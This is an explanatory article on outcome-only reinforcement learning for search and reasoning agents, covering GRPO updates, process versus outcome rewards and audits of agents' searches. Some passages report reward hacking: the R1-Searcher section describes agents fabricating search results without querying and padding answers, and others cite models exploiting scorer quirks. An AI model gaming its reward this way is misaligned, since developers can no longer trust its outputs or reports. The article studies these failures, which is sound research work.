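# Outcome-only reinforcement learning for reasoning and search agents

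## What is trained, what is rewarded and why it matters

A language model becomes an agent when its developers let it take several actions, such as querying a search engine, reading the results, writing down a thought or messaging another model, before it gives a final answer. Reinforcement learning is one way to make it better at this. The developers have the model attempt a task many times, give each attempt a number called the reward, and adjust the model to make what it did in high-reward attempts more likely. In outcome-only training, the reward for the task depends only on the final answer.

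Search agents are a common case. In retrieval-augmented generation, the older approach, a system typically fetches documents once and then writes its answer. A search agent decides when to search, how to word the query and how to use what it finds (Lin, Wu et al., 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*). Developers used to teach these decisions with handwritten prompts or examples of good searches. With reinforcement learning, the model learns them by trial and error.

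### A team that checks a claim

Suppose a team of three agents checks the claim "The Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure until the Empire State Building opened." The claim is false because the Chrysler Building had already overtaken the tower. A question agent writes questions about the claim, such as which building first overtook the tower. A search agent turns each question into queries and reports what it finds. A verdict agent reads all of this and answers "true" or "false".

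An agent here is a language model, or one role that a model plays, that takes several actions. The three agents may be three separate models or one model under three sets of instructions. Each intermediate output, such as a thought, a question, a search query or a message to another agent, is a step. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the claim to the final verdict. An outcome reward is based on the final verdict, for example 1 if it matches the correct label and 0 otherwise. A process reward gives credit for one or more of the steps, such as a query that returns a page about the Chrysler Building.

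Researchers train systems like this. *Dr. MAS* (2026) includes a team with verifier, search and answer roles. The closest match to the example is ProFact, which Yang, He and colleagues built in *From Verdict to Process* (2026) for AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with questions and answers written by human annotators. One model handles the question, search and verdict stages, each with its own reward. To score the questions, a program pairs the model's questions with the annotators', measures how similar the wording is within each pair, and divides the total by the number of annotators' questions. It scores the question-and-answer pairs from the search stage in the same way. The verdict earns 1 if the label is right, and training on this reward alone would be outcome-only training.

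In the example, three very different rollouts all receive a reward of 1. In the first, the search agent finds the Chrysler Building and the verdict agent answers "false". In the second, the search agent finds only ticket prices, and the verdict agent still answers "false". In the third, the verdict agent writes that the Washington Monument was taller than the Eiffel Tower, which is wrong by more than a hundred metres, and concludes "false" from that. With two possible labels, a random guess would also receive 1 half the time. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) criticizes outcome rewards for rewarding correct guesses. It makes a matching criticism of process rewards, because a judge that rewards true statements will also reward a true statement that the evidence does not support.

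If developers score only the verdict, do the questions, queries and reasoning also become sensible, and how would anyone know? They plausibly do, because good questions turn up evidence and evidence improves verdicts, so over thousands of rollouts careless steps should lead to wrong verdicts more often than careful ones. The counterargument is that training strengthens anything that accompanies a right verdict, including shortcuts, and puts no pressure on a step to be good if it doesn't influence the verdict. Whether the steps become sensible depends largely on how strongly good steps are correlated with right verdicts in the task. It also depends on credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps deserve the credit or blame for a result.

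### The question in school mathematics

The question is older than search agents. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. They trained one 70-billion-parameter base model in different ways.

To train on outcomes, they gave the model five worked examples in its prompt and had it write 96 solutions to each problem. They kept the solutions that ended in the right number, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle. This method, called expert iteration, is an older and simpler form of reinforcement learning than the now-common group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each rollout against other rollouts for the same question. To train on process, they had the model imitate complete solutions written by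 people, without reinforcement learning. Human raters then checked 200 solutions per model, all with correct final answers, for wrong steps.

| Training | How one of 96 solutions was chosen | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only reinforcement learning | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
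| Outcome-only reinforcement learning | Checker trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Checker trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Checker trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produce nearly the same final-answer accuracy, but outcome training used only one to four tokens (word fragments) of human labelling per problem, while the other kind used hundreds. The difference in results is in the last column. For example, one problem asked how many face masks a character who uses six a day would use in two days. The outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and gave the correct answer, 12.

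The raters often disagreed, so the last column is rough. The majority-vote figures are 7.9% and 4.8% when counting only errors that both raters marked, and 31.7% and 18.0% when counting errors that either marked. The direction is the same under both counts and holds when a checker picks the solution, but the exact size of the gap is unreliable. The comparison also changes two things, since the process-trained model learned from human prose as well as from feedback on steps.

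In the same paper, however, outcome labels produced something close to step feedback. One checker, a model that scores solutions, was trained only on whether the final answer was right. Its scores still agreed with human labels for the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they rewarded the solver with this checker's scores, wrong steps among correct answers fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

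They warn against expecting this elsewhere. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also discourages wrong steps to some extent. In other domains, getting the right answer depends less on getting the steps right. This seems especially true when the answer is a true/false verdict on a claim, since a search that finds nothing useful still has an even chance of ending in the right verdict.

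*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), a recent rerun with GRPO, got a different result. It trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on the same problems. Its process reward was the share of the model's steps whose calculated value matched one in the reference solution. Process rewards led to 63.73% correct final answers, against 53.75% for outcome rewards. But in a sample of 45 questions, only 10 solutions (22%) were logically well formed under process rewards, against 18 (40%) under outcome rewards, although the paper's abstract says process rewards produced more valid steps. The process-trained model wrote long chains of sums, many of them right, that repeated or contradicted one another. A mixture of nine parts process reward to one part outcome reward produced the most well-formed solutions, 27 (60%), and nearly as many correct answers, 61.10%.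 The sample is small, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that rewarding steps doesn't guarantee good reasoning either.

### Why outcome rewards became the norm

On school problems, Uesato and colleagues had seen little difference between the two ways of training a checker, as the last two rows of the table show. In 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues, compared them on the much harder MATH dataset and found a significant advantage for step labels. With the step-trained checker choosing among sampled solutions, the system solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. Lightman and colleagues also released the 800,000 human step labels used to train the checker. However, their checker only ranked solutions from a fixed model. When such a checker supplies the reward in training, the model gets thousands of chances to learn to write solutions that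 the checker overrates.

Practice moved in the opposite direction after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a reasoning model with GRPO and two rewards. One was for a correct answer, which a program could check. The other, with equal weight, was for correct formatting, mainly putting the reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward scored the reasoning itself. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its reasoning grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts.

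DeepSeek had tried process reward models, which are learned models that score each step, and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is difficult, since automatic labelling may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the trained model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage, and retraining the scorer to keep up takes more resources. DeepSeek granted that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers or guiding a search, and said its failures did not prove the approach unworkable.

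These reasons apply unevenly to a fact-checking team. The first is much weaker, because questions, queries and messages are already separate steps, and only the free-form thoughts between them are hard to divide. The second is stronger. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that work on step scoring has concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic alone can settle whether a step is right, whereas a step in a search task must also be checked for whether the retrieved passages support it. The third still applies. *VeriGate* (2026) cites later work in which models trained directly on learned step scores exploited quirks of the scorer without reasoning any better.

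Labelling is also expensive. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their annotations, partly because annotators disagreed too much, and ended up with 9,856 step labels covering 1,560 solutions to school problems. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists cheaper methods that have appeared since. Math-Shepherd continues a solution many times from a given step and scores the step by how often the continuations end correctly. This needs no annotators, but the label then measures whether a step tends to lead to right answers, so it is again based on outcomes. *LeanPRM* itself draws its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. This works for mathematics, but no equivalent exists for factual claims such as one about the Eiffel Tower.

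DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the company stressed that the method depends on a reliable check of the answer. An AIME answer is a whole number between 0 and 999, so a lucky guess is rare. Search researchers applied the method to smaller models and easier targets. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the exact-match reward used by the system Search-R1 as the field's default. Exact match rewards the model only when its final answer is identical to a reference answer after simple normalisation.

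### What would count as a good step

Reasoning can be "sensible" in some ways but not others. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the many existing measures into four groups. Three properties matter most for a fact-checking team.

A step is correct if it agrees with the evidence and follows from what came before. The line about the Washington Monument is incorrect by this definition. Lee and Hockenmaier treat the two requirements as separate criteria, and a search agent can meet one and fail the other, by misreporting a page or by drawing a bad conclusion from a page it reported accurately.

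Steps are coherent if each relies only on what came before it. Suppose the verdict agent makes a correct statement about the Chrysler Building, which no question, query or report has mentioned. That step is correct but not coherent with the earlier ones. Coherent steps can also lead to a wrong verdict, for example if the search agent wrongly reports that the Chrysler Building was built in 1935 and the verdict agent reasons from that date. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on final answers made solutions to GSM8K problems more coherent, and warns against treating coherence as correctness.

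A step affects the verdict if changing or deleting it would change the verdict. Researching the colour of the tower's paint may produce a correct and coherent step that has no effect on the verdict, while a false step can affect it greatly. This property differs slightly from what Lee and Hockenmaier call utility, a step's contribution to reaching the *right* answer, because a step that leads the team to the wrong verdict also has an effect. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states in its title that training on outcomes does not ensure that steps affect the verdict.

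Even in mathematics, correct answers can often come with invalid reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which invalid reasoning with a correct answer reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems, far higher than any rate in the GSM8K table. They also note that researchers use "faithfulness" to mean either that a text is consistent with its sources and earlier steps or that written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Here, a step is faithful if it follows from the evidence and thoughts before it and affects what comes next. A careful reader with the sources can judge from a transcript whether a step follows from what came before, but testing whether it affects what comes next requires altering the step and rerunning the rest.

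## How one final reward changes every step

GRPO gives the same credit to every token the model wrote in a rollout. If the verdict scored above the group's average, the update makes all the questions, queries and thoughts that led to it more likely, and if it scored below, the update makes them less likely.

### One update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning with language models. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from each point in a text. The prediction can change from token to token, so PPO can in principle credit the step where the predicted reward rose. But the second model needs a lot of memory and computing power, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. GRPO avoids both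 problems by dropping the second model and comparing whole rollouts with one another.

An update starts with the model attempting the same claim G times. A program scores the verdicts, which gives the rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, and works out each rollout's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token that the model generated in rollout i receives this one number. The training program then changes the model's parameters θ to increase

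$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\sum_t m_{i,t}}\sum_t m_{i,t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta k_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the rollout. It starts at 1. When the advantage is positive, raising the ratio raises J, so training makes the token more likely. A negative advantage has the opposite effect.

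The clip function limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. With ε = 0.2, training stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it has risen by 20%, and stops lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once it has fallen by 20%. Rare tokens therefore gain probability slowly, since one that starts a batch at 1% stops gaining at 1.2%. *DAPO* (2025) changes GRPO in several ways, including raising the upper limit so that rare but useful tokens can gain probability faster. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so the ratio was still 1 and clipping had no effect.

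The term $\beta k_{i,t}$ is an optional penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one, then k = q − log q − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) set it to zero for its search agents, following the argument in *DAPO* that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway.

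The mask $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for text that the search engine returned. Without it, a correct answer would train the model to reproduce the pages it retrieved, and a wrong answer would train it to avoid their wording. The pages still influence the reward through the verdict, but the update doesn't treat them as the model's actions. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also applies the mask to the drift penalty.

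Suppose the fact-checking team attempts the Eiffel Tower claim four times:

| What the search agent found | Verdict | Reward | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chrysler Building | False | 1 | +1 |
| Ticket prices | False | 1 | +1 |
| The Chrysler Building, which the verdict agent overlooked | True | 0 | −1 |
| Ticket prices | True | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Code that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives ±0.87 instead.) The update makes the verdict "false" more likely for this claim. It teaches the search agent almost nothing, because each kind of query received one positive and one negative advantage of equal size. When training a team of agents, developers must also decide whose rewards to average, and some compute a separate advantage for each agent.

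### Groups that agree, and groups that almost agree

If all four verdicts had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been zero. Equal rewards in a group give the model nothing to learn from, so only the drift penalty, if there is one, can still change it.

Once a team reliably gets a claim right, outcome-only training on that claim can't improve the steps it takes. If the verdict agent always reasons about the Washington Monument before correctly answering "false", the reward won't discourage this, although training on other claims might change the habit.

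Unanimous groups are common when claims are easy. If each verdict has a 90% chance of being right, 43% of groups of eight will be unanimously right. In *DAPO*'s training runs, the number of questions that the model always answered correctly kept rising. *DAPO* discards unanimous groups and samples more questions until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends this change first for mathematics, but notes that the discarded rollouts still take computing time. Filtering keeps the batches useful, but the model learns nothing from the discarded claims.

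Nearly unanimous groups have the opposite problem. With seven right verdicts out of eight, the right ones each have an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. Every step of the failed rollout, including any good queries, is pushed down seven times as hard as each step in the other rollouts is pushed up. The sevenfold ratio comes from subtracting the mean, because one failure must balance seven successes. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.33 here, then makes all eight advantages about three times as large. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises this division for giving extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the exact weight for large groups. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, GRPO weights a small improvement in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2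 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.95. Dr. GRPO, the variant that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes, leaves out the division, so the weight is the same for every question.

The same paper objects to dividing by the length of the rollout because this penalizes long failures less per token than short ones. Each token takes 1/200 of the penalty in a failed rollout of 200 tokens, but only 1/800 in one of 800 tokens. This may explain part of the growth in reasoning length that DeepSeek observed. A search agent that fails after four searches would likewise receive a smaller penalty per token than one that fails in a shorter rollout.

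### A query that helps, but not always

Suppose the search agent writes good queries half the time. A good query leads to a right verdict 70% of the time and a bad query 50% of the time, so 60% of verdicts are right overall. The standard deviation of the reward is √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49. In a large group, a right verdict then has an advantage of 0.4/0.49 ≈ +0.82 and a wrong one −0.6/0.49 ≈ −1.22.

The expected advantage is (0.7 − 0.6)/0.49 ≈ +0.20 for a good query and (0.5 − 0.6)/0.49 ≈ −0.20 for a bad one, so training favours good queries on average. But 30% of the good queries are in failed rollouts and receive an advantage of −1.22, while half of the bad ones receive +0.82.

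For the difference to stand out from the noise, it should be at least about two standard errors. With n rollouts of each kind, the gap in success rates is 0.2 and its standard error is √((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)/n) = √(0.46/n), so the gap equals two standard errors when n = 4 × 0.46/0.2² = 46. The number is the same for advantages because dividing by 0.49 scales the gap and the standard error equally. Even with 46 rollouts of each kind, the observed gap would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Smaller benefits take many more rollouts to detect. If good queries raised the success rate by only five percentage points, from 57.5% to 62.5%, it would take about 770 rollouts of each kind.

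Training runs usually include many thousands of rollouts, so 46 is not a large number. But the calculation assumes that the model treats all good queries alike. Queries for different claims use different words, so the model has to learn what the good ones share, such as naming a rival building instead of repeating the claim. Each query also gets the same advantage as every other step in its rollout, so the successes and failures of those steps add noise.

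Now suppose the verdict agent ignores the search results, perhaps because it remembers the answer from its earlier training. Good and bad queries then lead to right verdicts equally often, so the expected advantage of both is zero, and more rollouts don't change that. Training still makes individual queries more or less likely, but for reasons unrelated to their quality. It could even discourage searching if the verdict agent did better from memory than from search results it understood poorly.

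### Good searches in failed rollouts

In this example, good queries make up 37.5% of the penalised queries (0.3 out of 0.3 + 0.5). Wu and colleagues estimated the corresponding share for real search agents. They trained three open models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Each model made five attempts per question, with up to four searches per attempt and three Wikipedia passages per search. The reward was F1, which measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer, or zero if the output had the wrong format.

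To find wrongly penalised steps without human labels, the researchers used all the documents that successful rollouts for the same question had retrieved, which they called "silver" documents. A rollout counted as successful if its F1 was the best in its group and at least 0.7. They classed a penalised search step as likely correct if it had retrieved only silver documents. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 43.97% of the penalised steps met this test. Such steps were more common among early searches, after which more can go wrong.

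Silver documents are only a proxy for a good step, so Wu and colleagues checked how well the proxy works. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge 100 steps for each possible number of silver documents, from none to all three. It rated 17% of steps helpful with no silver documents, 39% with one, 59% with two and 83% with three. The researchers also examined 100 steps with only silver documents themselves and found 89% helpful. The 44% estimate therefore includes some unhelpful steps and leaves out some helpful ones, and the true share could be higher or lower.

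The proxy also works only when lucky answers are rare, and they are common with true/false verdicts. In the Eiffel Tower example, the rollout that found only ticket prices and answered "false" would count as successful, and the page of ticket prices would become a silver document. A fact-checking team would need a stricter test.

Wu and colleagues' correction, CalibAdv, multiplies a negative advantage by 1 − c, where c is the share of the step's documents that are silver. If two of the three documents are silver, an advantage of −0.9 shrinks to −0.3. A model could exploit this by repeating a search that had worked, so CalibAdv sets c to zero when a step's reasoning or results overlap too much with those of an earlier step. CalibAdv also supplies the tag that opens each thought, so that the model no longer receives conflicting training signals for it, and scales up the positive advantages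 of final answers until they balance the negative ones.

| Model | Average F1, standard GRPO | Average F1, CalibAdv | When standard GRPO collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.15 | 56.70 | Update 58 of 205 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.64 | 52.26 | Update 292 of 410 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.75 | 51.34 | Update 40 of 205 |

The averages cover seven question-answering datasets, and the mean relative gain is 11.8%. The last column matters because all three models eventually degenerated into garbled or endlessly repeated text under standard GRPO, and Wu and colleagues scored the last version saved before the collapse. CalibAdv ran to the end, so part of its lead may come from longer training.

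The researchers added the parts one at a time on the 7-billion-parameter model. Supplying the tag raised the average from 49.15 to 52.63, softening the penalties raised it to 56.25, and balancing the final answers raised it to 56.70. In a separate test, they halved every negative advantage on search steps, good or bad, instead of using the silver documents, and the average was 55.1. Knowing which steps were good therefore added only about 1.6 points, and much of the benefit seems to come from punishing search steps less in general. Having DeepSeek-V3.2 grade the steps gave almost the same average, 56.74, but each update took 67% longer and the run needed three times as many processors.

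CalibAdv corrects only one of the two errors in the worked example. It doesn't change the positive advantages of search steps, so a bad query still gets full credit in a rollout that happens to reach the right answer.

### How much data outcome supervision needs

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from final verdicts doesn't take vastly more data than learning from step labels, despite the noise.

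The learner has a fixed collection of n rollouts, each with H steps, that one model produced in advance. Each step has a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. The learner sees every step's reward under process supervision but only the sum under outcome supervision. It also has a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, one of which is the true one. Finally, the data must cover the relevant behaviour, meaning that any state-action pair a policy (a way of choosing actions) would produce must appear in the data at least 1/C times as often as it would under that policy.

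Their method picks the candidate whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed outcomes. It then fills in the missing step rewards and runs any algorithm designed for process supervision. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error in a policy's estimated value is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The learner therefore needs a number of rollouts proportional to H³C/ε², ignoring the logarithmic factor, to bring the error down to ε. This number grows polynomially with rollout length, not exponentially.

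Jia and colleagues showed that the data need to cover only individual actions, which resolves the earlier worry that they would have to cover whole rollouts. Suppose there are ten steps, each with two equally likely actions that don't affect which state comes next. A particular sequence of ten actions turns up once in 1,024 rollouts, but each individual action turns up in half of them, so C = 2. The proof relies on rollouts that pass through the same state. What happens after that state doesn't depend on how the rollout got there, so the data combine different beginnings with the same range of endings. If the fitted rewards were too high for one common beginning and too low for another, no ending could cancel both errors, and the totals would fail to match. Large errors can therefore persist only around states that the data rarely include, and the coverage condition makes those states rare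 for the new policy too.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that, in the worst case, outcome supervision still needs H times as many rollouts as process supervision, where H is the number of steps. For a ten-step task, that is about ten times as many. The extra rollouts add real expense, but it is bearable if step labels cost much more than verdicts on the final outcome.

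A fact-checking team breaks several of these assumptions. A good question and a good query get no reward if the verdict agent then misreads the page, so the outcome isn't a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie studied the extreme case, in which a rollout succeeds only if every step does. They constructed H-step problems where any learner working from a fixed collection of rollouts needs at least 2^(H−2) of them to get reasonably close to the best policy, which is more than 260,000 for 20 steps.

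The coverage condition is also much harder to meet with language models. If the state is the entire text so far, two rollouts hardly ever reach the same state. Covering every state then amounts to covering every rollout, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) likewise places long reasoning processes outside the theorem's scope when C grows exponentially with the number of steps. The theorem could still be informative if many different transcripts were equivalent in practice, for instance because they contained the same evidence, but one cannot assume that they are.

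GRPO also differs from the method in the theorem because it generates new rollouts as it learns and does not estimate the hidden step rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, analysed learning from new rollouts and found outcome rewards almost as efficient as step rewards under a similar coverage condition. But they also constructed two-step problems in which outcome rewards require exponentially more rollouts as the number of features behind the reward grows. Like the method in the theorem, their algorithm fits step rewards to the outcomes. Both theorems therefore concern how much a learner could extract from outcome rewards, and GRPO may extract much less. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical gap between outcome and step supervision probably comes from the algorithms.

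Even if every assumption held, the result would not guarantee readable or faithful steps, because it concerns the policy's expected total reward. If that reward is 1 for a right verdict, two equally accurate teams are equally good, even if one reasons from the Chrysler Building and the other from the Washington Monument. The fitted step rewards are not reliable grades for individual steps either, because only their sums have to match and errors with opposite signs can cancel out. In the theorem, "process supervision" means seeing the separate parts of the same total. Developers who reward faithful reasoning often want something that total doesn't include, and more verdicts won't provide it unless unfaithful steps also make wrong verdicts more likely.

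## Training one search agent on its final answer

In 2025, several research groups trained single search agents by rewarding them only, or almost only, for a correct final answer. The agents answered questions much better than earlier retrieval systems using the same models. Other researchers then checked the searches and reasoning behind those answers. Most of these experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, factual questions with short answers, and Wikipedia as the source.

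### The Search-R1 recipe

Jin and colleagues' system, Search-R1, starts with a short instruction that the agent must think whenever it receives new information, can search if it lacks knowledge, and should answer once it needs nothing more. When the agent finishes a query, generation pauses while a program sends the query to a search engine and inserts the top three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The agent then continues with the passages in its context. If it writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a line telling it to rethink. A rollout ends with an answer or after four actions.

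Jin and colleagues rewarded the model only when its final answer exactly matched the reference answer. They added no reward for correct formatting because their trained model already followed the format well.

Jin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into Google, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one page. They tested on these and five other collections. Their best 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 43.1% exact match, against 30.4% for ordinary retrieval-augmented generation with the same search engine. The same kind of training without a search engine reached 27.6%, so the agent's advantage depended on searching as well as on practice with the questions. With 3 billion parameters, the best agent reached 32.5%, against 27.0% for ordinary retrieval. Jin and colleagues report the gains over retrieval as 41%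 and 20% in relative terms.

One of its example questions is where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born. A model trained without search wrongly named Beyoncé as the singer and answered "Houston". The Search-R1 agent looked up the fragrance, found that it was Britney Spears's, then looked up her birthplace and found that it was McComb, Mississippi. It searched a third time, for McComb's location, before giving the right answer. Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification. But just before that search, the agent wrote that it still needed to find out "which city and state that is", though it had just read both. The reward would have been 1 with or without this search.

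These results are for PPO. With GRPO and five rollouts per question, the larger agent reached 39.6% at best and the smaller one 33.6%. GRPO learned faster at first, but its reward collapsed in long runs, as Wu and colleagues also found.

There is good evidence that rewarding an agent for its final answer can shape how it searches. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) varied the search engine used during training. When the engine returned random noise, the agents learned to avoid searching. With a weak keyword-based engine, they searched often but inefficiently, and with stronger engines, training was more stable. The agents evidently learned whether searching was worthwhile without being directly rewarded for it.

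The number of passages per search also mattered. In the original Search-R1 experiments, agents that received one, three or five passages averaged 37.5%, 43.1% and 40.0%, respectively. Jin and colleagues suggest that one passage often misses the answer, while five include so much irrelevant text that the agent may learn to ignore what it retrieves. If so, an outcome reward can train an agent to ignore evidence that is usually unhelpful.

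### ReSearch and R1-Searcher

*ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The reward was the word-overlap score F1, except that an answer with no overlap still earned 0.1 if its formatting was correct. The models were trained only on MuSiQue, whose questions require linking two to four facts, and tested on MuSiQue and three other collections. The smaller agent averaged about 16 percentage points higher on exact match than Iter-RetGen, an untrained method that alternates between retrieving and writing. The gains on the other three collections suggest that the agent learned search skills that apply beyond MuSiQue.

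*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a search agent in two stages. In the first, which used 350 questions, the agent earned 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct formatting, regardless of its answer. In the second, which used 8,148 questions, it earned the F1 score of its answer, with a penalty of 2 for bad formatting. Only the second stage is outcome-only training, because a reward for searching is a process reward as defined here, though Song and colleagues call both stages outcome-based. The first stage was useful, since a Llama model trained without it answered from memory and never searched.

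Song and colleagues also found that their agents hacked the reward. Some wrote their own "search results" without sending a query. When an answer only had to contain the reference answer, agents often wrote long answers full of unnecessary information. The researchers repeatedly tightened the format rules to prevent this.

### Skipped, repeated and invalid searches

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, looked for bad search habits in agents trained on exact match alone. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using the Search-R1 recipe with GRPO, and pooled the rollouts from all seven test collections. They called a rollout deficient if the agent never searched, sent the same query more than once, or made an invalid search, such as one with a missing tag or an empty query.

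By this definition, 23.36% of the smaller agent's rollouts were deficient. Wang and colleagues compared them with the clean rollouts on exact match and on retrieval recall, the share of rollouts whose retrieved text contained the correct answer:

| Agent and rollouts | Retrieval recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, deficient | 43.23% | 19.78% |
| 3 billion parameters, clean | 64.48% | 52.04% |
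| 7 billion parameters, deficient | 37.43% | 17.40% |
| 7 billion parameters, clean | 67.92% | 56.90% |

The exact-match gap is less certain than the recall gap. Weighting the smaller agent's two recall figures by the number of rollouts gives 59.5%, which matches the overall recall in the paper. The same calculation for exact match gives 44.5%, but the paper reports 36.0% overall.

Even if both gaps are accurate, they don't show that the flaws caused all the lost answers. A hard question can cause both the flaw and the failure, as when an agent repeats a query because its first search found nothing. Pooling the test collections makes this problem worse. A comparable Search-R1 agent got 56.5% of one collection of trivia questions right but only 12.4% of MuSiQue. If deficient rollouts were more common on MuSiQue, they would look much less accurate even if the flaws did no harm. The recall gap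 also follows partly from how recall is defined, since an agent that never searches retrieves no text and so cannot recall the answer.

The flaws also explain only part of the agents' failures, since an agent can search for the wrong thing even when its query is new and correctly formatted. If the smaller agent's deficient rollouts had been as successful as its clean ones, its overall recall would have risen from 59.5% to 64.5%. Clean rollouts accounted for two thirds of its failures to find the answer and four fifths of the larger agent's.

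Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments also makes it less likely that deficient search behavior simply causes wrong answers. While developing DeSA, which trains searching before answering, they subtracted 0.2 from the reward of any deficient rollout in the first stage. The agent behaved more stably, but its final exact match averaged 34.7%, against 36.3% without the penalty. Wang and colleagues think the penalty made the agent worse at finding as much evidence as possible. Alternatively, repeated queries may mostly be a symptom of a search that is already going badly. A more direct test would be to replace a repeated query with a better one and rerun the rest of the rollout.

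It is also unclear how much outcome-only training is to blame. The audit compares a trained agent's rollouts with one another, so it cannot show whether training created the bad habits or merely failed to remove them.

### From thought to query, evidence to thought and thought to answer

Wang and colleagues' three flaws concern only the searches. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, also examined the thoughts between them. Their audit, part of a project called VERITAS that later uses the same measures as training rewards, checks three links in each rollout:

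| Link | When the link is faithful | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Thought to query | The query follows from a gap in knowledge in the preceding thought | The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Evidence to thought | The thought validly summarises, combines or draws a conclusion from the passages just retrieved | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Thought to answer | The last thought before the answer supports it | A program that looks for the answer's text in the thought |

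They applied these checks to published agents, including the 7-billion-parameter versions of Search-R1 and ReSearch, both trained from base models. A score of 1 would mean that every link passed.

| Agent and questions | Exact match | Thought to query | Evidence to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, Natural Questions | 48.0% | 0.935 | 0.685 | 0.808 |
| Search-R1, HotpotQA | 43.3% | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
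| ReSearch, Natural Questions | 39.6% | 0.869 | 0.707 | 0.877 |
| ReSearch, HotpotQA | 40.6% | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |

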